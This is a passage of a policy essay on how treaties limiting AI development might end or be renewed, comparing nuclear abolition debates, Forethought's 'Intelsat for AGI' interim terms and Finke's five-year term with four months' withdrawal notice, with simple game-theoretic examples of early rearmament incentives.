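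The two sides disagree about what a state could do with a short monopoly. Suppose two countries each need 30 days to build a bomb, and one starts five days before the other notices. It then has the only bomb in the world for five days. If the rival's work is in one known plant, a single weapon could stop it, and each side has strong reason to start first. If the work is spread across many hidden sites, the first state can achieve little in five days and the rival will soon retaliate, as Schell assumed. Acton (2016) asks under what conditions states would have little reason to rearm out of fear that an enemy might.

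Schelling thought that enough plutonium for a bomb could fit in the freezing compartment of a refrigerator. A state that hid such a stock could retaliate even after losing its plants, which would make attacking it less attractive. But nobody could verify that it had disarmed, so other states would have more reason to keep stocks of their own.

No country has tried the arrangement that Jonathan Schell proposed in *The Abolition*, so the debate rests on reasoning rather than evidence. South Africa dismantled its bombs, but it had no nuclear rival in the region waiting to rebuild.

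Attackers would find it harder to forcibly stop a rival from restarting an AI program than a nuclear one, because model weights are easy to copy and chips are spread among commercial data centers. This supports Schell's argument. But the first state to restart might not need to attack anyone. If its models sped up its own research, a lead of a few weeks could grow until other states could not catch up, even with their data centers intact. Waltz's and Schelling's worry therefore applies to AI if a short lead can become decisive; otherwise, states could safely restart a little later than their rivals.

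Schelling mentioned that both sides could avoid the race by agreeing on a crash program to rebuild small arsenals together, using the inspections already in place for disarmament. Brookings (2012) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. A consortium could agree on a joint restart before its exclusive rights expire, with a common starting date, equal limits on the first training runs, and inspectors who stay on site. In the two-state example, a restart that kept both states level would remove the gain of 4 and the loss of 6, and so any reason to prepare early. The agreement would be easier to reach at the start of the term, when no member knows who will be ahead at the end.

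### MacAskill's interim term

Forethought's draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI" sets out an interim arrangement. Members would make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If the project built AGI in 2030, the deadline would be 2035, but if it built AGI after 2040, the deadline would still be 2045.

The draft sets a deadline for new terms but has no rule for what happens if members miss it. The ban on training above the threshold might then continue or lapse, so a cautious member would have to prepare for both.

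MacAskill wants the arrangement to be temporary. Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, so it would be dangerous to fix the project's rules permanently at the start. The original Intelsat also began with temporary rules. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes in exchange for a promise to negotiate permanent terms later. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans expected to bargain from a stronger position by then. American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

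The new terms reduced American control. They capped the American share of votes at 40 percent, took management of the system away from an American company, and made it easier for members to set up their own regional systems. France and Germany had already agreed in 1967 to build their own communications satellites, named Symphonie. A member of an AGI project would have the same reason to build capacity before negotiations over permanent terms, and it could do so without planning to break any rule.

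Those negotiations began with a conference in February 1969, and the permanent terms took effect in February 1973, about three years after the target date. The delay did little harm because the interim agreements stayed in force until the new ones replaced them. Talks of the same length about AGI would use up four of the five years. MacAskill's plan would be safer with a similar rule that the old terms continue until members agree on new ones.

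But such a rule would favor the United States. Amendments to the treaty need two thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 percent, could block any new terms and keep the old ones. The other members might accept the rule only if the interim terms became less favorable to the United States with each year of delay.

Members could also disagree about when the five years begin. The draft lets a committee of experts decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI. The United States would gain from a late decision and most other members from an early one. No member could time its preparations precisely, because there would be no known last year as there is in the two-state example. But the uncertainty might lead some members to stay ready all the time.

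The countdown to expiry starts only after the project has built AGI, and by then the project may have a decisive lead. A national program that restarted five years later could be far too late. Members who expect this will prepare before AGI arrives, whatever the treaty's end date. If progress after AGI is slow, or the project pauses for safety, the last years of the term would again be the time to prepare.

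In the satellite case, the Europeans could wait because their position was improving. Forethought points out that the United States may be less willing to promise later concessions if its dominance is set to grow. Its partners would also have less reason to accept such a promise, since they might have no bargaining power left by the time they negotiated.

### Finke's five-year term and four months' notice

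In July 2026, Finke recommended that an agreement to limit AI have a first term of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members cannot agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they may extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

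Finke recommends a fixed term, despite its weaknesses, to give experts time to work out better conditions. A date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safe enough to develop, which Finke considers the most important test. A fixed date also lets developers prepare for the end of the term, and lobbyists could try to influence governments as a vote approaches.

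Whether the agreement succeeds depends on what members expect to happen at the end of the fifth year. Under Finke's plan, it ends unless members agree on something else, so a government that had prepared well could end it by refusing every proposal. Finke considers letting a subset of the members approve the next phase, which would make this harder. A rule that the limits continue unless a large majority votes to lift them would make it harder still, though some governments might then refuse to sign.

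The four-month notice period creates a second, shorter countdown. Finke based its length on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data center. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 72 percent had longer notice periods.

Four months' notice would protect members unequally. Once another member's withdrawal had released it from the limit, a member with a million suitable chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. A member with 100,000 chips would need 289 days, and one without a data center would spend the whole four months building one. A longer notice period would reduce each member's need for its own reserve in case another leaves, but it would hold members back while an outsider advanced. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

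Scher and colleagues would keep their agreement in force until superintelligence can be developed safely, so no state could plan around a fixed expiry date. But someone would have to judge when that condition was met, and Finke warns that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of a condition regardless of its purpose. Members that doubted the judgment would still have reason to hedge.

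Raising the limit in small steps, which Finke also envisions, would reduce the reward for being ready first. In the two-state example, if the treaty ended in four equal steps, a state that was ready before its rival would gain only 1 at each step. The burden of preparing in the last year before a step would be unchanged, so a state that expected its rival to wait would have nothing to gain by preparing. It would still prepare if it expected its rival to do so, because it would lose 1.5 if caught unready. Inspectors would still have to reassure each side before every step that the other was not preparing.
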